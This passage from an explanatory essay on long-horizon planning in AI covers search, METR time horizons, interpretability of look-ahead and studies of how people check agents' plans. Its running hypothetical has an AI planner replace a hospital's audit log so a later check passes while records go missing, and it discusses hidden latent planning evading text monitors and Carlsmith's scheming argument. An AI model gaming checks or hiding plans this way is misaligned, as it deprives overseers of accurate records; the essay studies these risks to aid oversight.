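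It is tempting to conclude that developers should measure how well a world model predicts the next step and expect longer plans as that improves. A small reproduction study is a warning against this. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images, and tested it in a simulated arena where a dot has to move between two rooms through a door. The planner tries out sequences of moves in the model and picks the one predicted to end nearest the goal. Singh compared three trained versions whose next-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven, using 50 episodes for each result:

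| Version, from most to least accurate | Goal 25 frames ahead | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's corrected version | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Version released by the original researchers | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's earlier version | 78% | 54% | 80% |

The more accurate versions did better for nearby goals, but for distant goals the least accurate version was best by a wide margin. The other two finished further from the goal, on average, than a dot that moved at random. This may be because the planner searches only 25 steps ahead. When the goal is further away, the planner has to estimate which position along the way is most promising, and next-step accuracy doesn't measure how good that estimate is.

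Singh's study is small, with each version trained only once, and the differences for nearby goals are not statistically secure. The distant goals come only from recordings in which the dot that generated the training data ran out of time, and it had reached its own target in just 1.5% of those. Such results can also change easily, and one apparent effect of walls disappeared in the corrected version. In a pre-registered test, the earlier version reached 79% of distant goals in the same room and 40% of those through the door, which looked like strong evidence that walls confuse this kind of planner. The corrected version reached 15% and 21%. This one case shows that better next-step prediction does not guarantee better long plans, but it does not show how often better prediction fails to improve them.

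### Searching through more futures

Even with a perfect world model, a planner has to decide which futures to examine. With b possible actions at each step, there are b^d sequences of d steps. If there are ten actions, looking six steps ahead means examining a million sequences, and each further step multiplies the computation by ten. Doubling the computation adds only about 0.3 steps. A planner that could narrow its choice to three plausible actions at each step would reach about twelve steps by examining the same number of sequences, but it would miss any plan that depended on an action it had ruled out.

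An agent can avoid this difficulty by not looking ahead at all. Wang and colleagues argue that a language model does roughly this when it reasons one step at a time. They describe such reasoning as a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score. If the better-scoring of two actions leads to a dead end and the other leads, a step later, to a reward of any size, the greedy agent gets nothing. Wang and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for any scoring rule of this kind. They also prove that beam search, which keeps several of the best-scoring partial plans, can fail in the same way however many it keeps. In some environments, looking just one step further solves the problem. The proofs show that such traps are possible, but experiments are needed to find out how common they are in practice.

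In experiments by Wang and colleagues on questions about linked facts, the greedy agent chose a tempting wrong first move 56% of the time in cases built to contain one. Beam search did so 72% of the time, and an agent that simulated a few moves ahead did so only 24% of the time. The researchers then built FLARE, a planner that simulates three moves ahead for each promising action, has a language model compare the results, and uses the scores to choose the first move. It makes only that move before planning again. FLARE made the wrong first move 18% of the time. It recovered after its first mistake in 30% of cases, compared with 5% for the greedy agent. On one set of questions, Llama 8B, a small model, slightly outperformed GPT-4o when the small model used FLARE and GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning in one of two agent frameworks. The two did about equally well in the other framework.

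Search doesn't fully explain results like these. Without the step that discards unpromising actions, FLARE needed 61,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to match the accuracy it had reached with 21,000. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, a standard step-by-step agent succeeded in 61% of tasks and the same agent with FLARE in 78%. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning, which did no explicit search while working, succeeded in 77%. Training may have taught it much of what FLARE computes during a task, although finding out whether such a network looks ahead requires examining its internal workings.

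### Practising on longer tasks

If training can teach a model to plan further ahead, the content of that training matters. Commercial models learn from so much varied text that it is hard to tell which examples taught them to plan. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on invented worlds of alchemy, farming and electronics. In each world, the model had to make a target item by combining ingredients according to recipes it learned in training, while ignoring ingredients it didn't need. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle ones six to eight and long ones nine or more. The test items were new combinations of familiar things.

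The researchers first compared models that named the next action directly with models that began by writing out how the ingredients would combine and what would result. Writing out these predictions raised the average success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks. It added 39 percentage points on medium-length tasks and 46 on long ones. The models that named the action directly learned faster and used fewer tokens, but their success rate levelled off sooner.

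They then varied how many long tasks the training data contained. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short test tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but under 1% of middle tasks and none of the long ones. It had learned the recipes but could not combine them. Compounding errors cannot explain a drop this large. The model's average success on short tasks was 90%, so even if each of those tasks had been a single step, its error rate per step would be about 10%, and with independent errors it should still finish a nine-step task 38% of the time.

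A few longer examples made a large difference. With 5% of the available middle-length tasks in its training data, the model solved 52% of middle tasks. Long tasks required more examples. A model trained on all the short and middle tasks solved 3% of the long ones, adding 5% of the long tasks to its training data raised this to 11%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%. So a developer cannot assume that a planner that does well on short plans will also do well on long ones, and a modest change in the training data could produce a jump in ability. This is a reason to expect the sudden gain in Alfour's thought experiment, but a weak one, because these gains came from training on plans of the same length as the test.

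The quality of the examples mattered as much as their length. When two-thirds of the styles of example in the training data showed poor decisions, the model kept some ability on short tasks but failed almost completely on the others. Giving it more attempts per task did not fix this. Men and colleagues also studied training after this first stage, and found that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result gives the model a mixture of useful and misleading corrections when plans are long. Learning step by step from a stronger teacher worked in a wider range of conditions, if the teacher was ideal. The models were small and the worlds had fixed rules, so these percentages are unlikely to carry over to a commercial model, but there are few other studies where researchers know exactly what their models had practised.

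### METR's task time horizon

METR measures the combined result of these changes on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's time horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means the agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself might need ten minutes or a day.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the estimate. METR runs a model about eight times on each of its tasks and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t:

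success = 1 / (1 + exp(b · ln t − a))

The fit gives a and b. The 50% horizon is the time, exp(a/b), at which the curve crosses one half, and METR finds the 80% horizon the same way.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March 2026 METR changed its modelling assumptions, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

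That figure is a lower bound. METR states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to test such a model. Its chart therefore can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

The chart is good evidence that models can complete longer tasks than before, but weak evidence about why. An agent writing software can run the program after every change and fix whatever breaks, so it may finish a 16-hour task with little foresight. The hospital's planner has to predict what will happen in month 9, because the missing log entries produce no error message in month 2.

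The essay on long tasks lists several reasons models might fail at them, and progress on any of these could lengthen the horizon. Long tasks are often less clearly defined, call for more judgment, and may require specialised knowledge. They give the agent more chances to make mistakes, and they take it further from the short tasks it trained on, to a point where its earlier mistakes may begin to mislead it. They also require it to manage its time and to give up on an approach that isn't working. METR avoids long tasks that split easily into short ones, so its long tasks differ from its short ones in kind as well as length. A lower error rate per step would therefore not explain the whole trend by itself. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share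 of the computing power developers pay for. This implies that rapid growth in that training explains some of that pace.

A developer who wants to know why a planner has improved has to measure the possible causes separately:

| What might improve | What to measure | Evidence that it lengthens plans |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | Accuracy at each step when the researchers supply the plan | Strong for simple, repetitive tasks, where Sinha and colleagues measured it; the 0.69/e formula is only a first estimate |
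| Recovery from mistakes | Success after a mistake that the agent made or the researchers inserted | Moderate; reasoning models resist their own earlier errors, and FLARE recovers more often than a greedy agent |
| World model | Match between predicted and actual situations many steps ahead | Moderate; wrong notes usually precede wrong actions in Song and Cai's environments, but Singh found that next-step accuracy was a poor guide to long plans |
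| Search | Success at different depths of look-ahead, with the same model | Strong where the planner can predict the effect of each move exactly; mixed with learned world models, where looking further can hurt |
| Practice on long tasks | Success on plans longer than those in training | Strong within one controlled study of small models, by Men and colleagues; untested at commercial scale |
| Any or all of these | Task time horizon | Strong evidence of a gain up to about 16 hours, and very little about its cause |

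## Evidence of look-ahead inside trained networks

A planner's behaviour often doesn't reveal whether it looks ahead, so interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, examine the network itself.

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. If a network looks ahead, some of its activations should carry information about its future actions or their results. It is harder to show that the network uses this information to choose its current action.

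### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

Researchers look for information about a network's later actions by training a probe, a small model that reads one particular fact from the network's activations. They record the activations at one moment and train the probe to predict what the network does later. The probe might work out the answer by itself, so they usually compare it with one trained on the activations of a network with random weights, or on the raw input.

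A successful probe doesn't show that the network is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but writing the next even number takes no planning.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it. Researchers run the network on two inputs that call for different outputs, such as two chess positions that differ by one piece. They then rerun it on one input, replacing a few activations with those from the other run. If the output changes, those activations were affecting it. Suppose a probe found "the check in month 9 will pass" in the hospital planner's activations in month 2. To show that this was why the planner replaced the audit log, researchers would have to change those activations and see whether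 it then kept the log.

Hanna and Ameisen build this requirement into their definition of latent planning, which is planning that a language model does not write down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later on, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

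A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" next regardless of the capital. Backward planning, which involves choosing an early step for the sake of a later one, is closer to what people usually mean by planning.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

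Games gave researchers clear early cases because the rules are fixed and anyone can check which future moves are good. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess engine. Leela normally runs a separate search through possible continuations, but the researchers examined only the network that suggests moves, so any look-ahead had to happen during a single pass through its 15 layers.

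"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it, and White checkmates with a rook. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land (the rook's destination in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had much less effect. A probe also predicted where the second move would land in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

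That move comes two half-moves after the one the network is choosing, where a half-move is one player's turn. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied later moves. The player's move four half-moves later affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The move six half-moves later had only a faint effect, and Cruz takes this to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it was comparing them.

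In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in world model. They trained probes to predict, for each square of an 8×8 board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. Changing the agent's internal representations steered it towards a different plan. The predictions cover the rest of the level, so the length of the plan varies with the level.

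*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network plans. Certain activations store the direction in which a box will leave each square. Learned connections between them extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

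This is the kind of explanation Christiano asked Alfour for, although it covers only one small network playing one game. It also supports part of Alfour's suggestion, since reinforcement learning produced a planning procedure that nobody had designed. Bush and colleagues found that the plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before acting. A developer who repeated both measurements during training could detect such an ability as it developed.

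Even a working look-ahead procedure may not determine what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move a chess network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead mechanism was active in these positions too. The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the preference for safety, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong. So judging a planner by a probe that finds good foresight may overestimate how well it will act.

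### "An accountant" and the rhyming couplet

A language model writes one token at a time. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". To choose "an" over the more common "a", the model has to represent the noun before it writes the article. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

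The researchers then broke the activations down into features, each of which responds to roughly one concept, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had wrongly preferred "a". The effect became much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so it seems to depend partly on separate features for choosing the article, not just on a direct association between "accountant" and "an". This meets both conditions for latent planning, but the model is planning only about two tokens ahead.

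Couplets require a longer horizon, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. The 14-billion-parameter model produced the rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

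To test for backward planning, the researchers compared two versions of the second line, one that the model wrote normally and one that it wrote while they amplified the new rhyme. They removed the last word from each. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, the second version should have led to it more easily, but both led to it equally well. The model usually planned little at the start of the line and looked back for the rhyming sound as the end approached. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", shortly before a phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that latent planning improves with size, but that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

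Anthropic researchers found stronger evidence of look-ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model followed a line of verse about grabbing a carrot with one ending in "rabbit". When the researchers changed its internal representation of "rabbit", both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing and patching on rhyming couplets, using models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. They examined activations at the line break, before the model writes the second line. The word that completes the rhyme comes about eight tokens later on average. Probes could predict this word from the line break, and in the largest model of each family they did clearly better from the line break than from the next position. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency.

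Patching gave a different result. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the other rhyme, in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. The other models almost always kept their original rhyme because they relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even though the rhyme information was also present at the line break. The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts, and plausible values run from 48% to 78%.

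Gemma's result may also not be evidence of planning. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five components that copy information from the last word of the first line to the line break. These components may copy only the sound the next line must match, before the model has chosen a word. The test counted rhymes, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote the rest of the line to fit its ending.

### How far ahead the next step looks

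How far a model looks ahead also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models on several tasks and measured how much their activations before the first word of an answer revealed about their activations later on. They sorted the activations into a limited set of codes and calculated the mutual information between the earlier code A and the later code B:

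I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often the codes a and b occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the codes are unrelated, the result is 0. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 1 bit if each code has two equally likely values and either one determines the other.

The shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens when the task was to continue a sentence in an invented grammar, but it stayed high for later steps when the task was to find a path through a graph. On the shorter paths, the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first, as might happen if the model was working backward from the goal. They also contained 7.6 times as much information about an alternative correct path as about a dead end. On longer paths the ratio was only 1.45, and the model found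 a correct path 60% of the time, compared with 92% on the shorter ones. The researchers use the measure only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning, and it does not show that the model acts on the shared information.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed two models as they reasoned through 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on those tasks. In one task, the model had to count how often a digit appeared in a list and say whether the count was even or odd. After the model had counted all but the last digit, a probe still predicted the answer no better than chance, although the last digit was in the prompt. One step later, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. The researchers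 also used probes to predict the model's next eight tokens. Even for the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time only for the first two of those tokens.

Xu and colleagues call this a myopic horizon. The counting task is weak evidence for it, because the model may have had a complete counting procedure without having the total in advance. The test of upcoming tokens avoids this problem, and its result agrees with Ma and Rui's for ordinary text. But a probe can miss information stored in a form it cannot read, and Xu and colleagues did not change any activations to test the effect.

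| Network and task | How far ahead | Evidence that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess network (Jenner and colleagues, Cruz) | Two half-moves clearly, four in most types of puzzle, six faintly | Patching, strongest at two half-moves |
| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Up to the end of a level | Changing the plan steers the agent |
| Qwen-3 14B, "an accountant" (Hanna and Ameisen) | About two tokens | Changing the features changes the article |
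| Qwen-3 8B and 14B, couplets (Hanna and Ameisen) | To the end of the next line | For the rhyme, but not for the words before it |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets (Ma and Rui) | About eight tokens | Patching, for the rhyme only |
| Small models, path-finding (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Up to four intermediate points | None |
| Models reasoning in text (Xu and colleagues) | About two tokens | None |

### Why these horizons say little about a twelve-month plan

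Eight tokens is about six words. The hospital's plan runs for a year, and a planner carrying it out would write a great deal along the way, including the plan itself, progress notes and commands to other programs. It can read all of this later, so it can follow a long plan without much look-ahead in any single pass, as a person can follow a long recipe one line at a time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of more than 7,000 tokens of reasoning per question, even though probes could predict very little of that text in advance.

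If models need to write down long plans, a supervisor can read them. Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning because a model that could plan at length without writing anything down might pursue a secret goal without alerting anyone who monitors its text. They found little complex planning of this kind. But the models in these experiments are well behind the strongest ones of 2026, and the ability can appear between one model size and the next. Patching at the line break had no effect in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 but a large effect in the 27-billion-parameter version.

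A planner can also carry out a harmful long plan without internal look-ahead. Once reinforcement learning has taught the hospital planner to prefer the daily summary, it may replace the log in month 2 without representing month 9. Researchers who searched its activations for a plan to fool the check would find nothing, but the records would still be lost.

None of these measures of internal planning depth has passed the tests needed to show that it predicts foresight in the real world. Such a measure would have to rest on interventions showing that changing the represented future changes what the planner does now. It would have to count decisions that depend on one another rather than tokens, because a thousand-token report may contain no such decisions and a ten-token command may erase a database. The futures it finds would have to come true at a stated rate. Models that score higher would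 also have to do better on new long tasks than their size or error rate per step would predict, especially on tasks where an early mistake shows up late.

Such a measure would also have to cover what the planner writes down, and researchers could apply the idea behind patching to text. They could change one sentence in the hospital planner's notes from month 2 to say that the check in month 9 uses a list of individual records instead of a daily count. A planner that had chosen the summary to pass the check would now have a reason to keep the detailed log. If it replaced the log anyway, its choice probably did not depend on what it expected in month 9. Researchers could repeat the test with changes to events one week, one month and six months away to estimate how far ahead the planner's expectations affect its actions.

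## What checking a plan requires, and how well people and models do it

Researchers cannot yet read a planner's expectations about month 9 from its activations, so a supervisor mostly has to judge the plan as written. A plan can be good in four different senses, some much harder to establish than others.

| Property | The hospital committee's question | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
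| Feasibility: the planner can carry out every step | Will the new database be running before copying starts? | What each step needs, and what earlier steps leave in place |
| Success: the plan reaches its goal | Will all 400,000 records be in the new database? | How every step affects the goal |
| Harmlessness: the plan has no forbidden effects | Will anything happen, during the year or later, that the hospital would refuse? | Every effect of every step, and everything the hospital would refuse |
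| Optimality: no better plan exists | Could another plan do this more cheaply or safely? | Every rival plan, and a way to compare them |

The hospital's plan is feasible, but whether it succeeds depends on how many records are lost in copying. Even if none are lost, the plan isn't harmless, because it replaces the only record that would have revealed a loss.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) uses a standard definition of a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal conditions hold. This definition requires a plan to be feasible and successful but not harmless or optimal, so a plan can meet it and still include actions its supervisor would have forbidden.

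### What a computer can verify

Computer scientists have studied planning in simplified languages where they can prove how hard each task is. The best known is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. It describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it. Taking the action makes some facts true and others false. For example, the agent can take the action "copy the cardiology records" only when "the new database is running" is true, and doing so makes "the cardiology records are in the new database" true.

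Validating a STRIPS plan is simple. The checker starts from the initial facts, confirms that the first action's conditions hold, updates the facts, and repeats this for each action. It then checks whether the final facts satisfy the goal. With n facts and H steps, the number of operations is roughly proportional to n × H. A 40-step plan in a world of 60 facts needs a few thousand operations, which a computer finishes almost instantly. This check would also catch interaction flaws, because it tracks how each step changes the conditions for later ones.

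Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows polynomially (no faster than a fixed power) with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe no method solves them all in polynomial time.

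This doesn't prove that checking a plan is easier than making one, because plans can be extremely long. Suppose an agent has to turn on a row of n switches that all start off. It can turn on a switch only when all the switches to its left are on, and doing so turns those off again. Two switches take three steps, three take seven, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. With 30 switches, the shortest plan has more than a billion steps. With 60, a computer that checked a million steps per second would need about 36,000 years. The checking time is polynomial in the length of the plan, but the plan's length can be exponential in the size of the puzzle. When the rules cap plans at a modest length, a plan can be hard to find but is quick to check.

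A computer can look for forbidden effects in the same pass by testing after each step whether a forbidden fact has become true. But it can only test facts that someone has put in the model. Suppose the hospital's model has facts for "the log is detailed" and "the summary exists", but none for "someone can tell which records are missing". The plan would pass even if nobody could tell which records were missing. This is less of a problem when checking whether a plan succeeds, because whoever sets a goal has to state it, while nobody can easily list everything they would refuse. The model must also be trustworthy. If the planner supplied it, any error in the planner's predictions would reappear in the check.

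The checks are harder when a plan's steps have uncertain effects. If each of 20 steps can turn out in two ways, there are more than a million possible sequences of outcomes. A checker could simulate 1,000 of them at random and estimate the chance of success to within about three percentage points. But about 90% of the time, none of the 1,000 simulations would include a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

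To show that a plan is optimal, a checker has to rule out every better alternative, and the number of possible alternatives multiplies with each added step. Showing that a plan is not optimal takes only one better plan, which the checker can validate like any other. In STRIPS, proving that no shorter plan exists is in general as hard as deciding whether there is a plan at all.

### A plan to make a billion dollars

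Many hopes for scalable oversight rest on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. You ask an AI system for a plan, and then for further steps as events unfold. Assume the system can find a plan that works, seeks only the reward you give for each suggestion, and cannot seize control of that reward. If you can recognise good steps, Carlsmith argues, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to a billion dollars. You would benefit from superhuman planning over a year without building a system that has year-long goals.

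You can test the feasibility of most steps by trying them, and the plan doesn't need to be optimal, because any plan that earns the money will do. So the argument depends on whether you can judge the other two properties, success and harmlessness.

To judge whether a step will succeed, a checker has to predict how customers and competitors will respond, just as the planner did. But the checker doesn't have to repeat the search, in which the planner may have rejected a thousand ideas. Checking is therefore much easier than planning when the main difficulty is the number of candidates, but it may be nearly as hard when the main difficulty is predicting consequences.

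The accuracy you need also depends on how rare good plans are. Suppose one in a thousand plausible plans would make a billion dollars, and you judge good and bad plans correctly 90% of the time. If plans reached you at random, you would approve about 100 bad ones for each good one. Carlsmith's planner does better because it can find a plan that works. But like the planner that submits whichever draft looks best, it would choose a failing plan that you are certain to approve over a working plan that you approve nine times in ten. So your accuracy on the plans it would submit matters more than your average accuracy.

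Checking that a plan is harmless raises a different problem. Carlsmith points out that some outcomes are much easier to reach than others, and that far more plans lead to unpoisoned drinking water next year than to a billion dollars. Most business plans won't poison the water, even if they aren't designed to avoid it. But harm can still be hard to detect in a plan that causes it. A scheme that pays early investors with later investors' money can look successful for months, because each payment looks like evidence that the business works. Carlsmith excludes such cases by assuming that you can tell which plans are legal and ethical.

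He accepts that some important tasks may not be "checkable" in this way, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of building steerable nanotechnology. He also notes that if the system can talk you into rewarding plans that won't work, you get plans that look good and fail, rather than plans optimised for an AI takeover. Those outcomes are different, but the hospital would lose its records in both.

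### Can people tell which plan will help them?

Balepur and colleagues tested whether people can predict which of two plans will work better for them. Their 126 participants answered 300 multi-step questions in school mathematics and trivia, using a calculator or a web search. For each question, participants chose which of two plans written by language models they expected to help more. They then received one of the two at random, one step at a time, and had three minutes to answer. The researchers scored each plan by how often and how quickly people succeeded with it, adjusting for differences in skill.

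Most participants preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked to judge the same pairs, chose correctly for 58.7% and 56.3%. Reward models, which developers train to predict how people will rate an answer, did no better. The best result came from having a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans, but this identified the plan that helped people only 62.7% of the time, on trivia.

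These figures may understate how well people can tell which plan is more helpful. Each plan was used only about seven times on average, so some of the "more helpful" labels must be wrong, and wrong labels pull every judge's score towards 50%. When two plans were about equally good, no judge could reliably predict the label. But participants were also about as accurate and as fast with plans they had preferred as with plans they had rejected, and that result does not depend on the labels.

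The mistakes show why predicting success is hard. One trivia question asked which country originated the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Participants preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when somebody tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, which worked every time. In 100 failed attempts that the researchers examined, most failures came from sound steps that the person or the agent carried out badly. So a plan's success also depends on who carries it out, which the text of the plan may not reveal.

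### Can people find the errors?

People who misjudge whole plans might do better if they had to examine individual steps. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 participants AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, along with drafts that followed them. The warm-up plan had four steps and the others had six. The researchers planted errors in three plans: one had a wrong step, one was missing a step and one had irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

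Participants who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Answering the what-if question required participants to use foresight by imagining consequences, but this did not make them better at finding errors.

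Even the advantage for the assumption question is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks, it exactly reversed the groups' accuracy ranking, putting the assumption group last. It also reversed which tasks were harder. The paper nevertheless describes the two rankings as consistent. Both reversals would occur if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, but the paper does not mention this. The study is therefore weak evidence for either question.

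The researchers also interviewed a separate group of 12 people as they worked. Only four read the plan first. Five went straight to the draft, and a written plan is of limited use to supervisors who do that.

Looking at results does not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology employees who used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to complete tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

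The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a summary with citations, and 65% from a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three formats, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often did so because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", which the hospital committee could also say of its five-line plan.

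The third study compared the old interface with a new one that included the list of requirements and assumptions. Half of the answers participants judged were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface.

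The interface may have encouraged this confidence, because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. The hospital's final check has the same weakness.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when such a check passes. Each of the 36 participants worked on six short Python tasks with help from a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed the supplied tests, and sometimes it contained a defect that the tests could not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

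Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. Most had done some checking:

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
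| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between checking the code generally and checking for a particular way it could go wrong. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what could be wrong before seeing any sign of it.

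Expertise helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A recent visible failure may also have helped. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits a familiar worry that people relax their supervision once a system seems to work, so they may review a usually reliable planner less carefully when it is wrong.

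### AI judges

AI models don't get bored, and they can read a long record quickly. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well models judge agents' work, using 1,171 pairs of finished agent runs. Both runs in a pair attempted the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. A panel of three AI models scored the runs, and the researchers dropped cases that stayed ambiguous. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs and agreed with each other fairly well, though least well on complex planning.

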